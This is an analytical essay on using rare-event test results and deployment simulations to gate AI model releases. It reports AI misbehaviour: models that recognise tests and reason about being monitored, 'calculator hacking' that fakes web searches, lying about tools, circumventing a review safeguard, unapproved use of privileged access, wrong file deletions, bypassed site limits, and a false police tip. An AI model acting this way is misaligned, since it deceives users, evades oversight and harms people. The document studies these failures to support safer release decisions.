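
Some of these rates are based on very few events. Samples of the stated sizes would contain about four events for GPT-5.1, one or two for GPT-5.2 and 32 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5's rate would correspond to a fifth of an event, which is impossible, so that figure must come from a larger sample or from smoothing a zero. The paper gives no counts, so the 17.9-fold rise is hard to interpret.

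The fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 could easily be chance. If the two models had the same true rate, at least four of the six events would fall in GPT-5.1's sample 34 percent of the time. The rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is better supported. GPT-5.2 had two events in 200,000 replies and GPT-5.4 had 32 in 700,000. If their true rates were the same, a split this uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time.

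The hard-prompt test was probably small, which helps explain its zeros. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives extremism scores of 0.925 for GPT-5.5 and 0.962, 0.981 and 0.981 for the three GPT-5.6 models. These scores fit four, two, one and one failures in 53 prompts. If the earlier models were also tested on 53 prompts, each zero only put an upper bound of 5.5 percent on the failure rate for such prompts.

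A zero on that test is compatible with the rate in use. Suppose one conversation in 500 touches on extremism and GPT-5.4 mishandles 2.3 percent of those. This alone would produce 4.6 events per 100,000 replies, yet a test of 53 such conversations would still find no failures 29 percent of the time. The model may also fail in situations that nobody thought to include in the test.

Using the zeros to make a forecast made matters worse. For each behaviour, the team fitted a line relating the older models' failure rates on hard prompts to their rates in use, both on a logarithmic scale. For extremism, the line gave a forecast of 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 46. No model had failed on the hard prompts, so the test results had almost no variation to fit. If every model had faced the same number of prompts, the forecast would have been the geometric mean of the three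 earlier rates in use, about 0.5 per 100,000. It was probably lower because the models answered slightly different numbers of prompts.

The simulated rate of 1.3 per 100,000 was closer, but still too low by a factor of 3.5. It corresponds to about two events in 200,000 replies, which gives a two-sided 95 percent interval of 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000. The simulated rate was 1.3 for all three new models, while the rate in use varied nearly sixfold. In the study, the simulation still counts as having predicted all three directions correctly, because the comparison is between the new model's simulated rate and the old model's. For GPT-5.4, that comparison was probably based on two events for the new model and one for the old.

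A zero can be misleading even when it comes from a sample of real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.2 a score of 100.0000 percent on extremism in a sample of its actual replies, but the later study put its extremism rate at 0.8 per 100,000.

### Non-violent wrongdoing

This category covers help with illegal conduct that involves no direct physical violence. According to Williams and colleagues, the failure rate on hard prompts fell from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 to 0.0 percent for GPT-5.4. The rate in use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies, which is still about 80 events in 700,000 replies. The estimated rate was 0.7 per 100,000 from the hard prompts and 12.0 per 100,000 from the simulation.

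OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) revises GPT-5.2's failure rate in this category from 7.7 percent to 0.7 percent, which removes much of the fall on the hard prompts. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models can change because it retests their latest versions and the evaluations vary. The example is therefore weak evidence that hard prompts exaggerate improvements, but the revision did not change GPT-5.4's zero or the 80 or so events in use.

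### Smoothing and a floor fixed in advance

This study measures forecast error as a ratio, so a forecast that is too low by a factor of two counts as just as wrong as one that is too high by a factor of two. A ratio with a zero in it has no usable value, so the team applied Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half an event to every count, before comparing rates. Zero events in 200,000 replies then becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000, and zero in 700,000 becomes 0.07 per 100,000.

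The formal comparison between forecasting methods also needs smoothing. For a forecast rate p and K events in N replies, the penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

A forecaster who sets p to exactly zero because testing found no events receives an infinite penalty if one later occurs, and so scores worse than any forecaster who chose a nonzero p.

For kinds of misaligned behaviour that nobody had listed beforehand, the team instead registered a prediction that none would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at or above a fixed rate of about 3 per 100,000 replies. The team assumed that an automated audit of the replies would find any unfamiliar behaviour that occurred at least ten times. It also allowed for up to ten new behaviours and a total error of 5 percent, or 0.5 percent for each behaviour.

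The floor follows from these choices. Let λ be the expected number of occurrences in the sample. The chance of seeing nine or fewer has to be 0.5 percent:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005, which gives λ ≈ 20.0.

Dividing by 700,000 replies gives 2.86 per 100,000. The rule of three gives 0.43 per 100,000 for one known behaviour that the grader never misses. Requiring ten occurrences raises this to 2.24, and also allowing for ten behaviours raises it to 2.86. Applying the same requirements to the file agent's 10,000 baseline runs would give a floor of 0.2 percent, almost seven times the pooled upper bound of 0.03 percent.

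The audit found no new behaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. That result assumes the audit will catch any behaviour that occurs ten times, but there is little evidence for this. In a retrospective check, the audit did find "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. But this behaviour was fairly common. If the audit recognised only half of the occurrences of a rarer behaviour, the detection floor would double to 5.7 per 100,000. In three of the four models, the rate of extremism in use was below even the original floor.

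### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts predicted large changes. The rate at which the model lied about its tools rose from 65 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted 198.

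Overall, though, the simulation did no better than assuming nothing would change. It had the smaller penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly larger, and the test for an advantage gave a p-value of 0.66. Williams and colleagues point out that it did better where it mattered, beating the previous rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It beat the previous rate for only three of the other nine. A developer does not know before release which behaviours will change, so the overall result is the fairer guide to how far to trust a new forecast.

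The comparison with hard prompts is more favourable to the simulation but less certain. The simulation gave better estimates than hard prompts for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). However, that result includes a correction made after the team had seen the outcomes, and the forecasts registered beforehand gave a p-value of 0.13.

The simulation was also better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. It was right on 12 of the 13 changes of at least a factor of 1.5, and the hard prompts were right on seven. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right on 20 and the hard prompts on 16. Most of that gap comes from extremism, where the hard prompts had three ties, which count as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 17 of 24 comparisons and the hard prompts on 16.

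The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, or about three events in 200,000. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000, or roughly 250 events in 700,000, which is 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the problem was how it ran the model, which it has since changed. Still, the behaviour that the simulation missed so badly was misuse of a tool, the same kind of failure as deleting the wrong file.

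Rates also change while a model is in use. In the median case, a behaviour's rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

Later releases have added little evidence about forecast accuracy. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2 for replaying GPT-5.5's conversations, with larger errors for rarer behaviours. That error measures how realistic the simulation is, not how well it predicts a new model's behaviour. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its methods too much.

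### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the runs from six groups of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

A model may recognise a test when asked without acting on that knowledge. But in tests of scheming, 62 percent of GPT-5.2's runs contained reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it, compared with 0.12 percent in real use. A separate monitor judged that this reasoning influenced the model's decisions far more in those tests than in use. A zero from a test the model can recognise may therefore describe only how it behaves when it expects to be graded.

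OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that although Astra never attacked a decoy planted in a set of very hard hacking tasks, this does not show that the model would respect every boundary in real settings. The card also states that Astra's zero for circumventing the Auto-Review safeguard came from a special test that begins just after a refusal, not from the simulation of 54,000 coding tasks. In that simulation, Astra sometimes overreached, for example by using privileged access without clear approval.

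Zeros in the card's tests of office work are not stable either. Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0 percent without instructions to ask for confirmation and 0.3 percent with them. The instructions are unlikely to have made the model more disruptive, so the 0.0 percent was probably luck or rounding.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A developer cannot safely replay old requests with a new file agent on users' real folders, because the agent might delete the wrong files. Williams and colleagues instead tried having a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. This second model could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, and a database of earlier tool responses. It also had read-only access to network services.

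Another model then tried to tell real records from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation had none of this help and 49.5 percent when it had all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4's own coding work in this way also gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

A developer could do the same for the file agent with copies of folders from users who consent. Outsiders without such records can use public ones, though their estimates will be somewhat less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

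### Consequences for the five views

On the hard prompts for extremism, a rule that blocks a model after a single event would have passed GPT-5.4, which had the highest rate in use of the four models, and blocked GPT-5.5 and all three versions of GPT-5.6. Small tests can alternate between passing and failing for no clear reason. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists extremism scores for four successive Instant models that are consistent with zero, one, zero and three failures in 53 prompts. On a sample of several hundred thousand real conversations, the rule would block everything, because GPT-5.4 showed all 20 behaviours in use. The rule therefore needs a test in which a single event matters on its own, such as the loss of a user's only copy of a file.

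A developer who bases the threshold on a tolerable rate needs test runs that resemble real use, and replayed conversations resemble it more closely than hard prompts do. The upper bound accounts for chance but not for flaws in the simulation. Three events in 200,000 replies give an upper bound of 3.9 per 100,000, so calculator hacking would have passed a threshold of 10 per 100,000, but its rate in use was 35.2 per 100,000. To show that the rate in use is below 10 per 100,000 even if testing understates it 21-fold, the developer would need about 630,000 replies with no events instead of 30,000.

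The study also gives an idea of how much rates change between releases, which the 20 zeros cannot. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the median change was a factor of about 1.5, and four of the 20 behaviours changed by more than a factor of three. This supports using earlier releases as prior evidence, but with less weight. If wrong deletions can change as much as extremism did, the file agent's pooled bound of 0.03 percent should rise to about 0.17 percent for release 21. Chat behaviours may be a poor guide to file deletions, but using them is better than assuming no change.

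The evidence also supports changing the test until it records events. Outside extremism, the hard prompts predicted the direction of change almost as often as the simulation did, while a test that recorded no events predicted nothing. Failure rates on the hard prompts still had to be converted into rates in use, and for non-violent wrongdoing that conversion was wrong by a factor of 16.

OpenAI treats the simulated rates much as supporters of reporting would. The GPT-5.4 card describes them mainly as a check for regressions and says that a larger deterioration would have led the company to investigate further. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the forecast showed disallowed sexual content rising from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and OpenAI judged that this did not materially change the model's risk. Using the forecasts this way is reasonable given a typical error of 1.5 and an occasional one of 21, provided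 that someone repeats the measurement after release. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking was clear within two weeks of real traffic.

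## When to enforce, when to report, and what to do at the first event

Measurements after release would eventually show whether release 21 deletes more files than release 20, but the developer must decide before then whether to ship it. Supporters of the five views would decide differently, partly because they make different assumptions about whether 500 runs can distinguish a tolerable release from an intolerable one, how bad a false block is compared with a missed regression, whether a person can confirm an event by inspecting it, and whether users can undo the harm.

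Inspection matters because a confirmed event can settle whether a model is capable of a behavior at all, which a clean count cannot do. Kaur separates this question from how often the behavior occurs. If a reviewer would wrongly confirm an event one time in 100, a confirmed deletion multiplies the odds that the agent is capable of it by 100, whether the test had 500 runs or 5,000. A reviewer can be that reliable about deletions by comparing the folder before and after the run, but few could be as reliable about whether a reply was condescending.

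Thresholds should be stricter for harm that users can't undo. In ClinGuard, Wu and colleagues require more confidence before the system approves an irreversible action, such as a change to a patient's medication, than before it approves a low-risk administrative draft. For low-risk work, they also prefer having the agent revise its proposal to blocking the proposal.

### What enforcing costs and saves

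Suppose again that a fifth of releases are bad and delete a wrong file once in 1,000 runs, while the rest are good and do so once in 10,000. A gate that blocks a release if even one such event occurs in 500 runs stops 39 percent of the bad releases and 4.9 percent of the good ones.

Let q be the share of bad releases, s and f the chances that the gate stops a bad and a good one, M the cost of a missed regression and F the cost of a false block. Compared with a report that nobody acts on, the gate is worth enforcing when

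q × s × M > (1 − q) × f × F.

With a million runs a month, a bad release deletes 900 more files than a good one. If each deleted file costs $200 and the next monthly release replaces the bad one, M is $180,000. Per 100 releases, the gate stops about 7.9 bad ones, which saves $1.4 million, and wrongly stops 3.9 good ones. The developer should enforce the gate if a false block costs less than about $363,000, roughly twice M. Above that, a report is cheaper even if everyone ignores it.

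If users can restore a deleted file in a few minutes, the harm per deletion might be $10. M is then $9,000, and the gate is worth enforcing only if a false block costs less than about $18,000.

The developer also has to guess the share of releases that are bad. If a false block costs $100,000 and a deletion costs $200, the gate is worth enforcing when more than 6.4 percent of releases are bad. Assuming that a fifth are bad may be too pessimistic, because at that rate 20 releases would all have tested clean only 8 percent of the time. If one in 20 were bad, all 20 would have tested clean about a quarter of the time, and the gate would cost more than it saved.

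Reporting works better when the metric's owner can use the logs to tell bad releases from good ones. Suppose the owner stops three-quarters of the bad releases that recorded an event, but only a quarter of the good ones. The gate then beats the report only if a false block costs less than $121,000. If the owner stops good and bad releases equally often, the break-even point stays at $363,000, however diligent they are. A single log may provide little evidence of whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

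### Pausing for review

One event can also pause a release for review instead of blocking it outright. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which describes release decisions for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, gives each metric one of three modes. A failure in "observe" mode never affects the decision, a failure in "review" mode sends the release to a person, and a failure in "block" mode stops it. One failed case among hundreds is enough to trigger a review or a block. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose results vary by chance, also sends inconclusive results to manual review instead of blocking automatically.

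A pause is most useful if the developer collects more evidence during it. Suppose the developer responds to one event with 5,000 fresh runs and blocks the release if they contain two or more events. A bad release fails this second test 96 percent of the time and a good one 9 percent. If each pause costs $5,000, including $500 for the runs, the costs of missed regressions, false blocks and pauses over 100 releases are as follows.

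| Cost of a false block | Gate at one event | Pause and fresh runs | Report nobody acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2.22 million | $2.30 million | $3.60 million |
| $100,000 | $2.57 million | $2.33 million | $3.60 million |
| $500,000 | $4.13 million | $2.47 million | $3.60 million |

The gate is cheapest when a false block costs less than about $33,000, because then it isn't worth paying to find out whether the block is false. The pause is cheapest when a false block costs between about $33,000 and about $3.7 million.

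Most of the cost in the first two columns comes from the 12 bad releases that no rule about events can stop, because they had no events in their 500 runs. If the developer tested every release with 5,000 runs from the start and blocked at three events, the total would be about $0.6 million with false blocks at $100,000, including $50,000 for the runs. In this example, enlarging the test saves far more than choosing well between a gate and a pause.

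Someone also has to end each pause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every flag state who decides, the evidence, what is on hold and what event will restart it. It also advises converting percentages into the number of cases people will have to handle. Here one metric causes about 12 pauses per 100 releases, and 30 such metrics would cause about 350. A team that can't staff that many reviews should put fewer metrics in this mode.

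### Four metrics

The metrics below all have a baseline of zero confirmed events, but they call for different rules. The costs and tolerable rates are invented.

| Metric | Status | Bands for 500 runs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data nobody asked the agent to delete | Review | 0 normal; 1 pause; 2 or more block | A person can confirm it, and fresh runs can separate the rates |
| Destroying a live database and its backups | Block after an event, no verdict after a zero | 0 no verdict; 1 or more block | An event points to a rate far above the tolerable one |
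| Ending replies with unwanted offers of help | Report | 0 to 5 normal; 6 or more go to the team | A pause costs more than the fault |
| Misleading the user about finished work | Report flags, review confirmed events | No band for flags; 1 or more confirmed events pause | Most flags are false |

Two unrequested deletions justify blocking a release without further testing. With the same mixture of releases, exactly one deletion raises the probability that a release is bad from 20 to 61 percent, and two or more raise it to about 95 percent.

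Supporters of the single-event rule would still block after one deletion, because the agent has shown that it can do it. Those who start from tolerable harm would find the pause too lenient, because a release can pass with one event in 5,000 fresh runs, which leaves an upper bound of about 1 in 1,050. They would ask for the 47,000 runs that a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000 requires. Someone who relies on prior evidence might ask for less testing if release 21 differs from release 20 only in a help message. These disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data.

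For the database, suppose the developer would tolerate one loss in 10 million runs. A release with that loss rate would almost never record a loss in 500 runs, so a confirmed loss should block the release. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, a 2026 proposal for scoring whether an agent is ready for use, similarly treats a critical safety failure as a "hard block", which stops the release even if its average score is good.

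A clean test of the same length should not count as a pass, because it provides almost no evidence about a rate that low. *AGO AI Quality Gate* never treats missing evidence as grounds for promoting a release, and the same principle suits a zero from a test that was very unlikely to record an event. The developer has to rely on something else, such as database permissions that block the command. Keeping the gate does almost no harm if the developer labels a zero as "no verdict", though some supporters of reporting would drop it altogether because people may mistake a zero for approval.

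Unwanted offers of help might each waste one cent of a user's time. The fault would have to appear in 500,000 of a million monthly runs to cost as much as one $5,000 pause. The team uses the six-event threshold only to decide when to look at the wording. Someone who wants to block every regression would disagree, and so might a product manager who thinks the habit drives customers away. The product manager would be disputing the one-cent estimate, which the developer can test.

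**Misleading the user** is harder to judge. Suppose the grader catches half of the misleading replies and flags 1 percent of honest ones, which means about five false flags in 500 runs. Even if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, only about one flag in 21 is real, so blocking on any flag would stop nearly every release. In *EIO-Agents* (2026), a tool for evaluating agents, the rule on high-severity findings can block only if at least one of them is proven. In its financial services example, eight findings were severe enough to trigger the rule, and a fixed check of the tool-call record had proved one.

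It is probably right to fix the grader before debating thresholds, but until the grader is fixed, a person can read five logs per release.

A metric can be reported at first and enforced later, as evidence accumulates. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes three layers of tests for a chat system, only one of which is an automatic gate. The other two inform a manual decision, and teams can turn them into gates as they gain confidence in them.

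### The first event, step by step

The grader has flagged a wrong deletion by release 21, so the developer pauses that release and leaves release 20 in use. Someone without a stake in the release date then checks whether the event is real. They read the commands the agent executed and compare the folder's contents before and after, without relying on the agent's summary. If the user's request did include deleting the file, the developer ends the pause and records why the grader was wrong.

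Before anyone tries to fix the agent, the developer saves everything needed to reconstruct the run, including the full log, the prompt, a copy of the folder, the settings, and the versions of the model, tools and grader. A later reviewer may look for something nobody noticed the first time.

The next step is to repeat the same prompt in the same conditions, say 20 times. If the agent deletes the file in 12 of the 20 runs, engineers can reproduce the failure often enough to study it and test a fix. If it never deletes the file again, the original deletion still happened, and the upper bound on the failure rate for that prompt is still 14 percent. *EIO-Agents* reran five flagged scenarios five times each. Four failed every time, and the published averages suggest that the fifth failed at first and then passed all five reruns. A developer who kept only the reruns would have no record of that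 failure.

Repeating one prompt doesn't show how often the agent deletes files across all tasks. To measure that, the developer needs a sample of new prompts, drawn the same way as the original 500, with a size fixed in advance. The prompt that caused the deletion belongs in a separate set of known failures, which the developer must run on every later release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar practice, in which the company confirms failures that its auditing agents find and turns them into fixed tests for comparing models.

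The last step is to apply a rule that the developer wrote before the first event. In this example, the rule blocks the release at two or more confirmed events in 5,000 fresh runs. Kaur recommends registering decision criteria in advance because it stops people from reinterpreting a result once they know it. The rule should also state who may grant an exception and what happens if reviewers can't agree on an event. If the team changes the agent during the pause, the changed agent is a new release, and the team has to start the fresh sample again.

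### Reruns, and the event that started them

If a team repeats the 500-run test until it comes back clean, passing provides no evidence of safety, because any release with a true failure rate below 100 percent will eventually pass. An agent that deletes a wrong file in 1 percent of runs would need only about 150 attempts at the test on average, which would cost around $7,600 at ten cents a run.

The opposite mistake is to add the first event to the fresh sample. The developer ran the fresh sample because of that event, so the combined count always starts at one. If the agent's true rate is 1 in 10,000, the 5,000 fresh runs contain 0.5 events on average. Adding the earlier 500 runs and their event gives about 1.5 events in 5,500 runs, nearly three times the true rate. If two events block a release, one fresh event would then be enough, and the chance of blocking a good release would rise from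 9 to 39 percent.

The first event still counts as evidence. It is the reason for the pause, and it justifies setting the limit for the fresh sample at two events, even though three would be better for a release chosen at random. A calculation that covers every run of every release can also include the first event, because the data also include the clean tests that did not lead to a review.

### Revising the baseline

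Adding the event to the baseline makes the next event look more normal. After 10,000 clean runs, the predictive band under a uniform prior led to an investigation at one event in 500 runs and a block at two. If the developer adds release 21's 500 runs and one event, the chance of at least one event in the next 500 runs rises to 8.9 percent, and the chance of at least two rises to 0.6 percent. With the same cut-offs of 1 in 20 for investigating and 1 in 400 for blocking, the developer would investigate only at two events and block at three, so release 22 could delete one wrong file without triggering an investigation.

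The developer should keep the event in the record but not let it loosen the band automatically. Leaving it out would be dishonest if the developer also used the record to estimate the rate. The person responsible for the tolerable rate would have to approve any looser band in writing, after someone has explained the event. If the team finds the cause and repairs it, the earlier runs came from a different agent, and the team should mark in the record where the repair took effect.

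Hospitals that track rare infections also have to keep a recent rise from inflating the baseline used to detect it. Walberg and Brustad, in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control*, describe a Norwegian hospital trust that estimates its mean from a lagged moving window of 30 observations, so a sudden cluster of infections is compared with older results before it enters the average. A slow deterioration would still raise the mean, which is another reason to base the limit on a tolerable rate.

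### Counting the runs between events

Once events occur, the developer can record how many runs separate them. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) explains why manufacturers chart the gaps between defects when a process is so good that any reasonable sample usually contains none. These gaps vary from the start, whereas a series of zero counts shows no trend. *A note on the g and h control charts* (2021) discusses the g chart, which counts the items or trials between events, and cites James Benneyan's work from around 2000 on using it for rare adverse events in health care.

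If each run has an event with probability p, the chance that the next event comes within x runs is

1 − (1 − p)^x.

If events occur at a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000 runs, the average gap between them is about 10,000 runs. At that rate, there is a 5 percent chance of a gap of 513 runs or fewer, and a 0.5 percent chance of one of 50 or fewer. The developer could investigate when the gap is below 513 runs and block when it is below 50.

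Gaps carry over from one release to the next. Suppose release 21 deleted its file on run 240, and release 22 deletes one on run 300. The gap is the 260 runs left in release 21 plus 300 in release 22, or 560 runs, just long enough to avoid an investigation. Two short gaps in a row are much stronger evidence than one. At the tolerable rate, the chance that the next two events both fall within about 3,550 runs of the last one is 5 percent, compared with 87 percent at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

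The spacing between events also contains information that an overall rate hides. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* compares two anaesthetists who each miss a quality target in one case out of 40, but whose failures may be spread differently over time. Likewise, two deletions suggest a common cause if they are 30 runs apart, but not if they are 6,000 runs apart. Developers who run tests in parallel have to number the runs beforehand because the runs otherwise have no natural order.

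The usual limits, three standard deviations on either side of the mean, don't work for these gaps because their standard deviation is about equal to their mean. The lower limit would be roughly −20,000 runs, and no gap could be that short. The developer needs limits based on probabilities, as above.

Limits estimated from only a few past events are unreliable. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) simulated charts designed to give one false alarm per 370 events on average. With 30 baseline events, the actual average ranged from about 105 to 513 in the middle 90 percent of simulations. With 1,000, it ranged from about 315 to 422. At a rate of 1 event per 10,000 runs, collecting even 30 events would take about 300,000 runs. The developer should therefore calculate the limits from the tolerable rate, at least for the first few years.

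Hospitals can collect such a baseline because their events are less rare. *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines* reproduce an example from an intensive care unit that charted the days between bloodstream infections caused by catheters. Its baseline had 39 observations from January 2000 to October 2002. The unit counted only infections from catheters its own staff had inserted, so that changes in other departments could not affect the chart.

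### Anthropic's response in October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows how one company reacted to events that did little damage. Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers the cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

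Anthropic nevertheless cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The cutoff had previously covered only cybersecurity evaluations and some other high-risk ones, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. The company also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, but announced no change to web access in its customer products.

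This pause had a condition for ending it and applied to the testing environment instead of a release, so it didn't affect customers. Anthropic did lose some comparisons with other models, because developers often make them on web-search benchmarks that need the live internet. It had used exit conditions before. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that staff reassigned during an earlier pause could return to their old roles only after their teams met certain security criteria.

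Anthropic tested its new detection and blocking measures on the reported cases, and they stopped every one. Like rerunning the prompt that caused a deletion, this test shows that the repair works on known failures, but not how many unknown ones it would miss. If there had been ten cases, ten successes would put the lower confidence limit on the measures' sensitivity at 74 percent, and only if the ten were typical of the rest. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is still reviewing transcripts and is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions.

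The continuing review matters because an earlier search missed an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered what the company had found by July, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that a fourth incident, from January, came to light only afterwards. The wider search covered 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*) and was possible only because they had been stored.

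Noticing the event was the slowest part of the response. Claude sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police had treated the tip as spam and found no sign of a breach, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".
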